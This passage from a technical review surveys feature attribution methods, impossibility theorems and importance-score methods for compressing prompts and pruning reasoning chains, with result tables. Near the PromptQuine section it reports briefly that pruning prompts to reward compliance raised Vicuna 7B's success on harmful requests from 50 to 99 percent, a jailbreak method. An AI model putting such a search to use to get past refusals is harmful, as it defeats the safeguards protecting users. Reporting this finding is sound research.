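Feature ablation was the best at identifying the source of the answer, but its results varied greatly between models and datasets. Integrated gradients was much better at finding the answer word than at showing whether the model had used the passage. With two passages, MechLight removed 25 percent of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, and feature ablation removed 18 percent. All methods did worse on long passages.

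MechLight's lead in this comparison may partly reflect the extra information it uses. It chooses its attention head using both the model's answer and the rival answer, while the other methods receive only the model's answer. Contrasting an answer with a rival also helped gradient methods in Yin and Neubig's experiments.

MechLight and attention were biased toward the earlier of two long passages, while feature ablation and integrated gradients were biased toward the later one. These biases may come from the models, which can be more sensitive to some positions than others, or from the methods. Pruning a long prompt with any of these scores risks removing evidence because of its position.

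The framework also shows why a good result in an ablation test isn't enough to trust a ranking. With one contradictory passage, attention had the highest comprehensiveness of the four methods for Qwen2.5 7B on both datasets for which Sun and colleagues report that measure. Yet across the models, attention was among the worst at revealing whether the answer came from the passage. The ablation results also varied by model, since attention had the lowest comprehensiveness on the same two datasets for Pythia 6.9B.

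Tests with known answers also have limits. Sun and colleagues examined cases where the model copied the answer from the passage but the methods didn't rank the answer word in the top five. The methods had often highlighted punctuation, words from the question, or names close to the answer. Highlighting punctuation is probably an error, but a model needs the question and the club's name to find "Ankara", so their high scores may be right. The framework tests whether a method finds the source of a short answer, but it can't establish the correct score for every other word. It also leaves out answers that combine several passages, and cases where the passage agrees with what the model already knows.

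### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

Some limits follow from mathematics. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine methods with two properties that researchers often cite as advantages. A method is complete if its scores φ<sub>*j*</sub> add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the average output for a baseline:

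$$\sum_j \varphi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X_{\text{baseline}})$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to learn from a feature's score how the output behaves when that feature changes a little, for example whether it rises or falls. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed probability of recognizing a rise, over all models where the output rises, and specificity the guaranteed probability of recognizing a fall. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

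$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

Two functions of one variable show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. The first function is *f*(*x*) = *x*. The second rises as 3*x* up to *x* = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − *x*. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. But increasing the input slightly raises the first function and lowers the second. In general, bending a function far from the input can produce any score without changing the function's behavior near the input.

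The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously around the point of interest, that the baseline has some weight outside that neighborhood, and that the class of models is flexible enough to contain such bent functions, as ordinary neural networks are. Because the theorem covers the worst case, the methods might work better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

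For text, the theorem applies to small changes in embeddings. It doesn't directly cover the presence or absence of a token, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend it only to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A similar failure still occurs when tokens are removed, since Shapley values are the same for two copies of a door code as for its two halves.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features can make scores for individual features fail, even when the function is very simple, and that scores for groups can avoid the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair) at the same time. If one model relies more on the first of two words and an equally good model relies more on the second, no single ranking of those words can be right for both. This is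 a problem for anyone who computes scores with one model and shortens text for another.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem leaves several approaches open. Gradients reliably show whether a sufficiently small change matters, and complete and linear methods recover the behavior of a linear model exactly. One can also define the task precisely and query the model. Suppose a model's output changes by at most *L* per unit of a feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Testing *n* random points gives no false alarms and detects the change with a probability of at least

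$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 22 queries are enough for a probability of 90 percent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and an example with ten pixels needs about 20,000. Checking a proposed cut to a prompt is much easier because the user only needs to know what happens when one particular set of tokens is missing. A single run on the shortened text, with the original response held fixed, measures the effect on that response's probability.

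## Cutting prompts with importance scores

A program that uses importance scores to shorten a prompt works in five steps:

1. Choose a scorer, a unit and a retention rate. The unit is the smallest piece the program may delete, such as a token, phrase, sentence or passage. The retention rate is the share of the original tokens it keeps.
2. Mark the text that has to stay whatever its score, including instructions, numbers, negations and the question.
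3. Score the other units, delete the lowest-scoring ones until the prompt is short enough, and leave the rest in their original order.
4. If the cuts interact, delete a few units at a time and rescore the remaining ones after each round.
5. Test the shortened prompts on tasks that played no part in choosing the settings. Compare them with the full prompts and with random cuts of the same size.

Marking protected text is necessary because "not" is ranked like any other token. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) warn that their method can delete negations, numerical limits and safety rules, and advise against using it on prompts where every constraint matters.

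Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLingua*, give each part of a prompt its own retention rate. By default, their program keeps 85 percent of the instruction and 90 percent of the question, and takes the remaining cuts from the worked examples. If *L* is the length of the whole prompt and τ the overall retention rate, the rate for the examples is

$$\tau_{\text{examples}} = \frac{\tau L - 0.85\,L_{\text{instruction}} - 0.9\,L_{\text{question}}}{L_{\text{examples}}}$$

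Consider a prompt of 1,000 tokens, with 100 in the instruction, 50 in the question and 850 in the examples. If the program keeps 50 percent of the whole prompt, it keeps 44 percent of the example tokens, but that share falls to 8 percent if it keeps only 20 percent of the prompt. The instruction is only partly protected, since the program can still delete 15 of its 100 tokens, which could include a word like "not".

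The final test should cover more than accuracy. *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of six compression methods on 13 datasets in which compression also affected hallucinations.

### Known and unknown questions

Suppose a document contains the sentence "The board moved the meeting to Thursday because the hall had flooded." If a program shortens the document for a user who wants the day of the meeting, it can delete the last five words. If it shortens the document before anyone has asked a question, it should keep those words, because a later user may ask why the meeting moved.

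A program can cut more text if it knows the question, but it then has to process the full document again for every new question. Without a question, it can shorten the document once and store the result, but it can safely remove only text that no later question will depend on.

This also limits the choice of scorer. Leave-one-out effects and gradients usually require an answer to score against, as AT2's passage pruning did. Attention from the question to the document requires only the question, and token predictability requires neither a question nor an answer.

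A company may reuse a prompt template with the same instructions and examples for thousands of inputs, so its developers can score each part of the template by its effect on the model's accuracy on sample inputs with known answers.

### Token predictability

The simplest scorer measures how easily a language model could have guessed each token. Li, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, use it in a method called Selective Context. The score of a token *x<sub>t</sub>* is its self-information, a quantity from information theory:

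$$I(x_t) = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

One method scores each token by how unpredictable it is. A token with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 scores 10 bits. The method deletes low-scoring tokens on the assumption that the model given the prompt doesn't need them. A smaller model can compute the scores.

Selective Context adds up the scores of the tokens in each phrase and deletes the phrases whose totals fall below a chosen percentile. Longer phrases tend to have higher totals, so deleting half the phrases in one example left 57 percent of the tokens. Li and colleagues got better results with phrases than with single tokens or whole sentences.

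They compared the answers that models gave with and without the cuts. The table shows ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a maximum of 1:

| Content removed | Selective Context | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.714 | 0.666 |
| 50% | 0.642 | 0.576 |
| 80% | 0.464 | 0.450 |

With 80 percent of the content removed, the scores were hardly better than chance. GPT-3.5 also declined to answer 27 of 200 questions at that level and none when 20 percent was removed.

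Predictability can handle repetition better than leave-one-out effects do. If a prompt gives a door code twice, the first copy is hard to predict and the second is easy, so a program that cuts predictable text would tend to delete only the second. Selective Context loses this advantage because it scores each sentence separately. Li and colleagues designed it this way because models tended to give later text lower scores.

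LLMLingua first selects whole worked examples, preferring the least predictable ones. It then divides the prompt into segments of 100 tokens and scores each segment given the already shortened text before it. If the first copy of the door code has been cut, a second copy in a later segment is hard to predict again and scores high. The developers also fine-tuned the small scoring model on text from a large model to bring the two models' predictions closer together. When they cut scientific papers to about 175 tokens, the resulting summaries had a ROUGE-1 of 0.444, compared with 0.425 for Selective Context.

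*Selection-p* (2024) reports that LLMLingua's actual retention rate can differ considerably from the requested one, so a fair comparison has to count the remaining tokens. A more basic problem is that an unpredictable token, such as a misspelling or a random serial number, scores high even if it has no influence on the answer. The score is still a common baseline, including in work on cutting reasoning chains. For example, *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) compares it with the newer methods TokenSkip and MIST.

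### A trained keep-or-drop classifier

LLMLingua-2 uses a classifier instead of predictability to decide which tokens to keep. According to *Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens* (2025), GPT-4 first compresses a set of prompts, and a small model then learns to identify the tokens to discard. The classifier has 355 million parameters, according to *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (2026), while LLMLingua's scoring model has 7 billion.

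The classifier reads text in both directions, so later words can affect a token's score, which isn't possible when a model predicts each token only from earlier ones. But the training labels reflect GPT-4's choices about what to keep, not how much each token influences another model's answer.

### Attention from the question

Zhao, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Leveraging Attention to Effectively Compress Prompts for Long-Context LLMs*, introduced AttnComp, which scores a document by the attention it receives from the question. They place the question after the document, run Llama 2 7B on both, and record how much attention the last token gives to each token in the document. They use the 20 heads most active in retrieving information from the context and take the highest weight:

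$$\text{score}(t) = \max_{h \in H} a_t^{(h)}$$

Unlike an average, the maximum preserves a strong signal from a single head.

AttnComp deletes tokens in groups to avoid leaving fragments. It treats the tokens as points in a network, linked by the attention between them. A maximum spanning tree connects all the points through the strongest links without forming loops, and a clustering algorithm splits the tree into groups, typically phrases, clauses or sentences. AttnComp then deletes the groups with the lowest average scores.

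The table shows how often GPT-3.5 answered correctly when it received 20 documents and the tenth contained the answer. Zhao and colleagues took the figures for the competing methods from earlier papers.

| | Uses the question to cut | Correct answers | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | | 54.1% | 2,946 |
| Question without documents | | 56.1% | 15 |
| Selective Context | No | 24.7% | 791 |
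| LLMLingua | No | 23.5% | 775 |
| LLMLingua-2 | No | 43.6% | 748 |
| Choosing whole passages | Yes | 69.3% | 807 |
| LLMLingua-2 after choosing passages | For the passages only | 67.0% | 739 |
| LongLLMLingua | Yes | 71.2% | 748 |
| AttnComp | Yes | 73.1% | 647 |

All three methods that ignored the question did worse than giving the model no documents. LongLLMLingua adapts the predictability score to a known question by comparing how predictable each token is with and without the question.

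Most of AttnComp's gain comes from choosing passages, which it does before cutting tokens. Part of the gain may also come from a weakness of GPT-3.5, whose accuracy with the full prompt was 75.7 percent when the answer was in the first document. A model that handles long prompts better would benefit less from removing distracting text.

An experiment with another model, LongChat-13B, helps isolate the effect of the token scores. Choosing passages alone gave 64.0 percent accuracy. Also cutting tokens by attention raised it to 68.6 percent, but cutting them by predictability lowered it to 61.5 percent. AttnComp lost 1.5 points when it deleted single tokens instead of groups, and only 0.4 when it used all attention heads.

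On six sets of questions about long documents, AttnComp raised GPT-3.5's average score from 39.2 to 41.1 while cutting each prompt to about 2,000 tokens. On questions about scientific papers, however, the score fell from 43.3 to 38.8.

### Attention variance

*PIS* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses attention, but deletes the tokens whose attention scores vary most. It takes the scores from a small encoder model, so it doesn't need the question. To avoid losing important words, it multiplies the attention score by a measure that is higher for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, sets how much to cut from each sentence. *PIS* then randomly deletes whole sentences that closely resemble earlier ones, with a probability that rises from 1/6 to 1 as more similar sentences appear.

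When PIS cut prompts to about a third of their length, GPT-4o mini answered 89.1 percent of questions about meeting transcripts correctly. It scored 88.1 percent with the full transcripts, 87.2 percent with LLMLingua-2 and 68.9 percent with LLMLingua. On grade-school math problems, PIS matched the full prompt's accuracy of 80.2 percent at a third of its length and reached 79.1 percent at a fifth.

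These results support the system as a whole more than its variance rule. Accuracy on the meeting questions fell to 65.2 percent without any token cuts, but Chen and colleagues didn't report a version that kept the rest of the program and deleted low-variance tokens instead. Their theoretical argument equates an attention weight with the probability of a token given the preceding text, but attention weights are divided among the tokens already in the prompt, while the probabilities cover every token in the vocabulary.

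PIS's variance rule could conflict with AttnComp's rule. If the variance is across heads, a token that gets a high weight from one head and almost none from the others would be among the first that PIS deletes. AttnComp would keep that token if the head is one of its 20.

### Decomposition scores and the tasks that tolerate cuts

FrugalPrompt tests two scorers that trace how information from each input token moves through a small BERT model. GlobEnc combines attention rollout with vector lengths. DecompX splits every internal vector into the parts contributed by each input token and follows those parts through all components, including the feed-forward networks. Both use a version of BERT suited to the task, so the scores reflect the type of question but not the particular one.

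Raiyan and colleagues kept 80, 60 or 50 percent of the tokens and tested five models on 1,000 examples per dataset. These are the results for Llama 3 70B:

| | Sentiment | Commonsense questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 95.3% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| GlobEnc, 80% kept | 94.8% | 86.2% | 66.9% |
| DecompX, 80% kept | 94.9% | 83.9% | 81.8% |
| LLMLingua-2, 80% kept | 93.8% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
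| Selective Context, 80% kept | 92.0% | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| GlobEnc, 50% kept | 93.8% | 81.6% | 23.1% |
| DecompX, 50% kept | 83.9% | 77.0% | 40.9% |
| LLMLingua-2, 50% kept | 64.4% | 79.7% | 44.0% |
| Selective Context, 50% kept | 63.4% | 74.0% | 22.0% |

Sentiment classification still worked well after large cuts with GlobEnc, and summaries got only slightly worse, with ROUGE-1 falling from 0.235 to 0.228 at half length. Math results got worse with every method. Losing one number can make a math problem unsolvable, whereas a review usually contains several words that reveal its sentiment. PIS could preserve accuracy on math because it shortened worked examples, which a model can partly do without.

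GlobEnc led on sentiment, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because its scoring model was aligned with that task and the competing methods weren't. DecompX's developers reported more faithful scores than GlobEnc's, but DecompX did worse on most tasks, with math an exception.

Raiyan and colleagues also kept random tokens and the lowest-scoring ones. The table shows GlobEnc's results for o3-mini on sentiment and math, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on commonsense questions:

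| Tokens kept | Sentiment, 50% | Questions, 50% | Math, 50% | Math, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 93.2% | 82.7% | 33.2% | 72.4% |
| Random | 88.6% | 71.3% | 5.8% | 37.3% |
| Lowest-scoring | 62.6% | 62.5% | 1.4% | 4.0% |

The scores clearly helped, but keeping a random half of the tokens still gave 88.6 percent accuracy on sentiment. High accuracy after a cut is therefore weak evidence that a method found the right words. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some test questions in training, but acknowledge that general knowledge or leftover clues could also explain the results.

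Keeping the tokens ranked most important sometimes produced worse summaries than keeping random ones. When GPT-3.5 wrote summaries from the 80 percent of tokens that GlobEnc scored highest, the summaries got 0.146 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in word order. Random tokens gave 0.217 and the lowest-scoring ones 0.195. Any two selections of 80 percent share at least 60 percent of the text, so even a small difference in what is missing can matter. GPT-3.5 was an exception among the five models. Without the random control, its low score would have looked like an unavoidable result of shortening the prompt.

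*FRUGALPROMPT* also gives an upper bound on the harm from deleting a set *D* of *q* tokens:

$$\text{harm}(D) \le C\sum_{i \in D} s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,q(q-1)$$

The first term is the sum of the deleted tokens' importance scores *s<sub>i</sub>*, so deleting the lowest-scoring tokens makes it as small as possible. The second term adds γ for each pair of deleted tokens, because deleting both can cause up to γ of extra harm. If a prompt contains two copies of a door code, both leave-one-out effects are 0 and γ is 1, so the bound is 1, which equals the harm from deleting both copies.

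The number of pairs grows quickly, from 4,950 for 100 deletions to 19,900 for 200, and no ranking can reduce that term. The bound assumes that each token's score, up to the constant *C*, is an upper limit on the harm from deleting that token alone. Raiyan and colleagues didn't verify this assumption or estimate *C* and γ, so users can't work out from the formula how much to cut.

### Removing segments of a template

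Ablation becomes practical when the units are large and the template is reused many times. *ProCut* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt template into segments, such as the instructions, the worked examples and the placeholder for the question. It removes segments and measures how the average score on a task changes. The target output is therefore performance on a set of examples rather than the probability of one response.

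They compared leave-one-out effects, Shapley values, a LASSO surrogate and a greedy search that adds the most useful segment at each step. They also had a language model propose sets of segments to keep, tested each proposal and gave the results back to the model. This last method took about half as long as leave-one-out.

The experiments used GPT-4.1 mini on 12 tasks, with 20 examples for scoring and usually 100 for testing. The full templates scored 0.817 on average.

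| Segments kept | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.104 | 0.359 | 0.567 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.570 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Shapley values | 0.575 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| LASSO surrogate | 0.573 | 0.846 | 0.826 |
| Best combination, found by trying all | 0.567 | 0.847 | 0.834 |

The scoring methods were almost indistinguishable, probably because the templates had at most five segments and one of them mattered far more than the rest. Removing the question lowered performance by 0.52 to 1.00, depending on the dataset. Telling the model that it was an expert, or asking it to think step by step, changed the score by less than 0.04 in either direction. Much of the advantage over random cuts therefore comes from keeping the question.

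Cutting the same templates token by token can break their placeholders. Xu and colleagues repaired the broken placeholders by hand before testing LLMLingua and LLMLingua-2 on questions about short passages. At a 50 percent rate, LLMLingua scored 0.236 and LLMLingua-2 scored 0.058, while ProCut scored 0.832. At 75 percent, LLMLingua-2 scored 0.755, slightly higher than ProCut's 0.736.

Xu and colleagues used ProCut at LinkedIn, where they work, to cut a prompt for assessing job candidates from more than 2,200 tokens to about 300, and performance improved slightly. But they tested it on only 46 labeled examples, so one changed answer moves accuracy by about 2 percentage points. A rule that applies to one candidate in a thousand would probably get an importance score of zero, because it is unlikely to apply to any of the 46.

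### Training a module to imitate gradients

Computing gradients before every answer requires a backward pass, which can take more computation than the pruning saves. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore use gradient times input only during training in *Saliency-driven Dynamic Token Pruning for Large Language Models*. They insert small networks between the layers of a language model and train them to predict each token's score from its current vector. After training, the predicted scores determine which tokens to drop, so no backward pass is needed.

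Training penalizes both errors in the predicted scores and pairs in the wrong order. With π for the predicted score and π̂ for the gradient score, the penalty for a pair of tokens is

$$\log\Bigl(1 + e^{-(\pi_i - \pi_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\pi_i - \hat\pi_j)}\Bigr)$$

If the predicted scores differ by 2, the penalty is 0.13 when the order is right and 2.13 when it is wrong.

The model drops tokens in ten stages and keeps 90 percent each time, so 35 percent remain after the last stage. Earlier layers process more of the text, and the average layer processes 62 percent of the tokens. Dropped tokens can therefore pass on information before they are removed, unlike words deleted from a prompt.

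On a collection of long-text tasks, Mistral 7B scored 42.3 without pruning, 39.8 with the trained modules and 35.2 with LLMLingua-2 at a similar average reduction. The modules also made the whole process 1.31 times faster, while LLMLingua-2 made it slightly slower because its classifier takes time to run.

The gradient scores account for only a small part of this result. On four tasks with Llama 2 7B, modules trained without them scored 65.9, compared with 66.8 for the full method. The modules evidently learned most of what to drop from the remaining training objective, predicting the correct text after pruning.

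### One-time rankings against trial deletion

Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, compared gradients and attention with trial deletion as guides for pruning. They used GPT-2 and prompts with one worked example per class. For gradients and attention, they computed the scores once, averaged them over 200 inputs, pruned increasing shares of each prompt, and selected the version that did best on validation data.

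Their trial deletion goes through the prompt from left to right and tests the model's accuracy without each token. It accepts a deletion if accuracy stays above a threshold, such as 96 percent of the best result so far, and repeats the process until no more tokens can go. Small losses are acceptable because they may open the way to a better prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between prompts in parentheses:

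| | Movie reviews (SST-2) | Five-star reviews | Subjective or objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial deletion | 68.1 (10.6) | 39.9 (1.8) | 75.9 (2.5) |
| Gradient times input | 66.8 (5.2) | 33.9 (3.5) | 75.1 (1.7) |
| Gradient norm | 66.5 (7.5) | 33.6 (4.6) | 72.3 (0.0) |
| Attention, averaged over layers | 60.2 (4.1) | 30.2 (3.0) | 72.3 (0.0) |
| Attention, first layer | 57.3 (7.0) | 35.7 (4.8) | 74.7 (2.2) |
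| Unpruned | 54.2 (4.8) | 30.9 (5.2) | 64.3 (9.8) |

On SST-2, trial deletion beat gradient times input by only 1.3 points. With five prompts and a standard deviation of 10.6, the average is uncertain by almost 5 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Trial deletion's advantage on five-star reviews is more convincing. In the last column, two methods have the same accuracy and no variation between prompts, which suggests the best version was the same short prompt every time.

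Wang and colleagues concluded that one-time rankings are unreliable, because accuracy went up and down irregularly as they removed more tokens. With a good ranking, accuracy should rise as the program removes harmful or useless tokens, then fall once it reaches useful ones.

Importance scores describe the full prompt, so a token that was redundant at first may become the last copy of information needed for the answer once other tokens are cut. A gradient norm also doesn't show whether a token pushes the model toward right or wrong answers, so a program that keeps high-scoring tokens also keeps those that push it toward wrong ones.

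Rescoring helps when the importance of tokens changes, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. When Wang and colleagues tried deletions in different random orders, the searches ended at different prompts with very different accuracies. With Llama 3 8B, they also tested every possible deletion at each step and made only the best one. This search stopped after removing 9 percent of the tokens, because no single further deletion improved accuracy. Other searches found better prompts that were much shorter, so some tokens are worth removing only together with others.

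### Pruned prompts that read as gibberish

Wang and colleagues developed PromptQuine, an evolutionary algorithm that searches combinations of deletions. It starts with 30 copies of a prompt, creates variants by deleting one to four random tokens, and tests them on a small set of labeled examples. Variants that perform better are more likely to be used to create the next ones. After up to 10,000 variants, the algorithm uses a larger validation set to select the final prompt.

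The winning prompts often read as gibberish, but on six classification tasks with Llama 3 8B they raised average accuracy from 69.6 to 77.5 percent with about half the tokens removed. LLMLingua reached 68.1 percent after removing 30 percent of the tokens, and LLMLingua-2 reached 55.7 percent after removing 71 percent. With four examples per class, PromptQuine raised accuracy from 72.0 to 81.3 percent.

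Trial deletion produced similar prompts. An older OpenAI model solved math problems with 81.5 percent accuracy when instructed to work step by step to be sure of the right answer. Its accuracy rose to 86.7 percent when the instruction was shortened to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer."

The improvements depend on details that shouldn't matter to a human reader. When Wang and colleagues changed the separators, spacing and minor wording in the original template, PromptQuine's accuracy on one task ranged from 60.8 to 75.1 percent. A developer who edits such a prompt or switches models would have to run the search again.

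PromptQuine pruned prompts to raise accuracy rather than to preserve what the original prompt did, so a deletion that changed the model's answers counted as an improvement if more of them became correct. The same search can optimize for harmful behavior. When Wang and colleagues rewarded prompts for getting Vicuna 7B to comply with harmful requests, pruning raised the success rate from 50 to 99 percent.

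## Cutting reasoning chains

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Long chains take a lot of time and compute because the model generates them one token at a time. They are also a good test case for importance scores, because a math problem has a known answer and researchers can measure how much each token in the chain contributes to it. A clause in a prompt is harder to score, since it may matter for a question that nobody has asked yet. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as serving to support the answer, and distinguishes them from the English text that a reader sees in them.

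### Pruning, training and comparing

Deleting tokens from a finished chain doesn't save the computation that produced them. Researchers therefore use pruned chains to teach a model to write shorter ones:

1. A model solves training problems, and the researchers keep the chains that reach the right answer.
2. A scorer ranks the tokens in each chain, and a program deletes the lowest-ranked ones until a chosen share remains.
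3. The same model or another one trains on the questions, pruned chains and answers.
4. The trained model solves new problems. The researchers compare its accuracy with that of models trained on chains that other scorers pruned at the same retention rate.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, scored tokens with LLMLingua-2, the classifier trained on GPT-4's choices. They pruned chains at random retention rates between 50 and 100 percent and added the rate to each question, so that a user could later request a particular length. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (500 competition problems).

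| | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2% | 213 | 48.6% | 503 |
| TokenSkip, 90% | 86.1% | 198 | 47.8% | 448 |
| TokenSkip, 70% | 82.5% | 150 | 46.7% | 349 |
| TokenSkip, 50% | 78.2% | 113 | 40.2% | 292 |
| Original model, stopped early | 7.0% | 104 | 27.4% | 284 |

Part of the loss on MATH-500 comes from the test setup, which lowered the maximum length along with the retention rate and so cut off some chains. With the original maximum length and retention rates of 70 to 90 percent, the model scored 1.3 to 2.6 points higher than before training. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, shortened its GSM8K chains from 313 to 181 tokens and lost less than 0.4 points.

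In a later paper, *CtrlCoT*, however, Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that TokenSkip removed 43 percent of the tokens but lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on MATH-500 from 71.2 to 50.4 percent. They blame scorers built for general text, which can delete numbers, operators and logical connectives. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer had no special training in mathematics.

Fan and colleagues trained LLMLingua-2 on mathematical reasoning chains that GPT-4 had pruned, and had a model rewrite each chain more concisely before pruning it. This method reached 58.0 percent accuracy with 226 tokens, while TokenSkip reached 50.4 percent with 326. Asking the original model for a shorter chain kept accuracy at 71.0 percent but removed only 11 percent of the tokens.

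Like ROAR, these experiments measure the accuracy of a retrained model, which can learn to do without tokens that the original model relied on. High accuracy therefore shows that the pruned chains are good training data, but it is weaker evidence about which tokens the original model used.

### Greedy pruning

Singh and Hakkani-Tür introduced greedy pruning in January 2026, in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* It is a form of trial deletion:

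1. Remove one token from the chain, compute the log-probability of what is left, and put the token back. Do this for every token.
2. Permanently delete the token whose absence left the log-probability highest.
3. Rescore all the remaining tokens and repeat until the chain is short enough.

The order of deletion gives the ranking, with the most important tokens going last. With *Q* for the question, *R<sub>K</sub>* for the remaining reasoning and *A* for the answer, the procedure can use either of two objectives:

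$$\text{answer-only: } \log p(A \mid Q, R_K) \qquad\qquad \text{joint: } \log p(R_K, A \mid Q)$$

The answer-only objective preserves the probability of the answer. The joint objective also requires the shortened chain to remain text that the model considers likely. Deleting token *r<sub>i</sub>* changes the joint objective by

$$-\log p(r_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}) \;+\; \sum_{t \text{ after } i} \bigl[\log p(t \text{ without } r_i) - \log p(t \text{ with } r_i)\bigr]$$

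The first term is the token's own surprisal, which is removed from the total when the token is deleted. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.05, so its surprisal is about 3, and deleting it lowers the log-probability of the later tokens by 1. The objective then rises by about 2. Another token has a probability of 0.95, so its surprisal is about 0.05, and deleting it lowers the log-probability of the later tokens by 0.5. The objective then falls by about 0.45. Greedy pruning therefore deletes the surprising token first, whereas a scorer based on surprisal, such as Selective Context, starts with the predictable one.

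The result of a calculation is often predictable from the numbers before it, but later steps depend on that result. This helps explain which tokens remained when Singh and Hakkani-Tür pruned 1,000 GSM8K chains with the joint objective. Their pruning kept numbers, equations and other symbols far more often than random deletion did. It removed words that refer back to something, such as "she", "it" and "this", early on, and it removed verbal descriptions of arithmetic, such as "half" and "twice", faster than average. Pruning by surprisal instead removed symbols early and kept much of the narration.

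Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, also treat predictable passages as valuable. In one chain, two early uses of "Wait" had slightly above-average log-probabilities and introduced useful corrections, while two later ones were about four standard deviations below average and led to pointless rechecking. The researchers used this signal in reinforcement learning, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model shortened its chains from 6,252 to 1,476 tokens while its average accuracy rose from 61.9 to 62.7 percent. Their training also penalized excess length, so these results can't be attributed to the signal alone.

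Singh and Hakkani-Tür compared greedy pruning with other scorers by training two weaker models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on pruned chains from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. At every retention rate, Llama 2 did better on GSM8K with greedily pruned chains than with chains pruned by TokenSkip, H2O, surprisal or random deletion. Greedy pruning also did best on MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects. Surprisal and random deletion did especially badly after large cuts. The trained models also wrote shorter chains. When the training chains kept 70 percent of their tokens, average length on GSM8K fell from 189 to 134 tokens.

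Rescoring may account for part of this advantage. A ranking computed once on the full chain predicted later deletions less accurately than one recomputed shortly before each stage. But rescoring takes a lot of computation. Cutting a 250-token chain to 70 percent of its length takes 75 rounds and almost 16,000 trial deletions. Singh and Hakkani-Tür needed about 20 hours on eight H100 graphics cards to prune 8,000 chains.

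### When the chain already contains the answer

The answer-only objective produced worse students than the joint one. It also distinguished less sharply between kinds of tokens, and several categories survived at close to the rate expected by chance. This is probably because most chains state the answer before the model formally gives it. If a chain ends with "2 × 21 = 42", the model can copy "42" from there, so deleting the earlier steps barely changes the answer's probability.

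Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured how removing the reasoning chain changes the probability that four models assign to the answer tokens. The probability was about 99.6 percent or more with the chain and between 19 and 29 percent without it.

Mishra pruned attention heads rather than text, scoring each head by how much the loss on chosen tokens rose when it was removed. In two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, scoring heads on the reasoning tokens instead of the answer left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points higher after the same number of heads were removed. Results for two 7-billion-parameter models were inconclusive.

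Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because in the smaller models, scoring heads on the answer worked just as badly with the chain removed, when the answer was far from certain. The pruned model still has to write the reasoning itself, so it also needs the heads that make the reasoning possible. A student trained on pruned chains has to write its own reasoning too, which may be why the joint objective works better for it.

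### Gradient norms

Zhuang (2025), in *Adaptive GoGI-Skip*, scores a reasoning token by the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to *h<sub>t</sub>*, the token's internal vector at one chosen layer. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components:

$$G_t = \left\| \frac{\partial\,(-\log p(A \mid \text{chain}))}{\partial h_t} \right\|_1$$

One backward pass gives the scores for the whole chain. The program then keeps a larger share of tokens wherever the model is uncertain about the next one, and limits how many tokens in a row it can remove. This limit protects connectives such as "therefore", which may have small gradients but link the steps of the argument.

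On GSM8K, Gemma 3 4B answered 89.9 percent of problems correctly with 113 tokens after this training, compared with 89.6 percent and 258 tokens before it. TokenSkip at a 50 percent retention rate reached 84.3 percent with 133 tokens.

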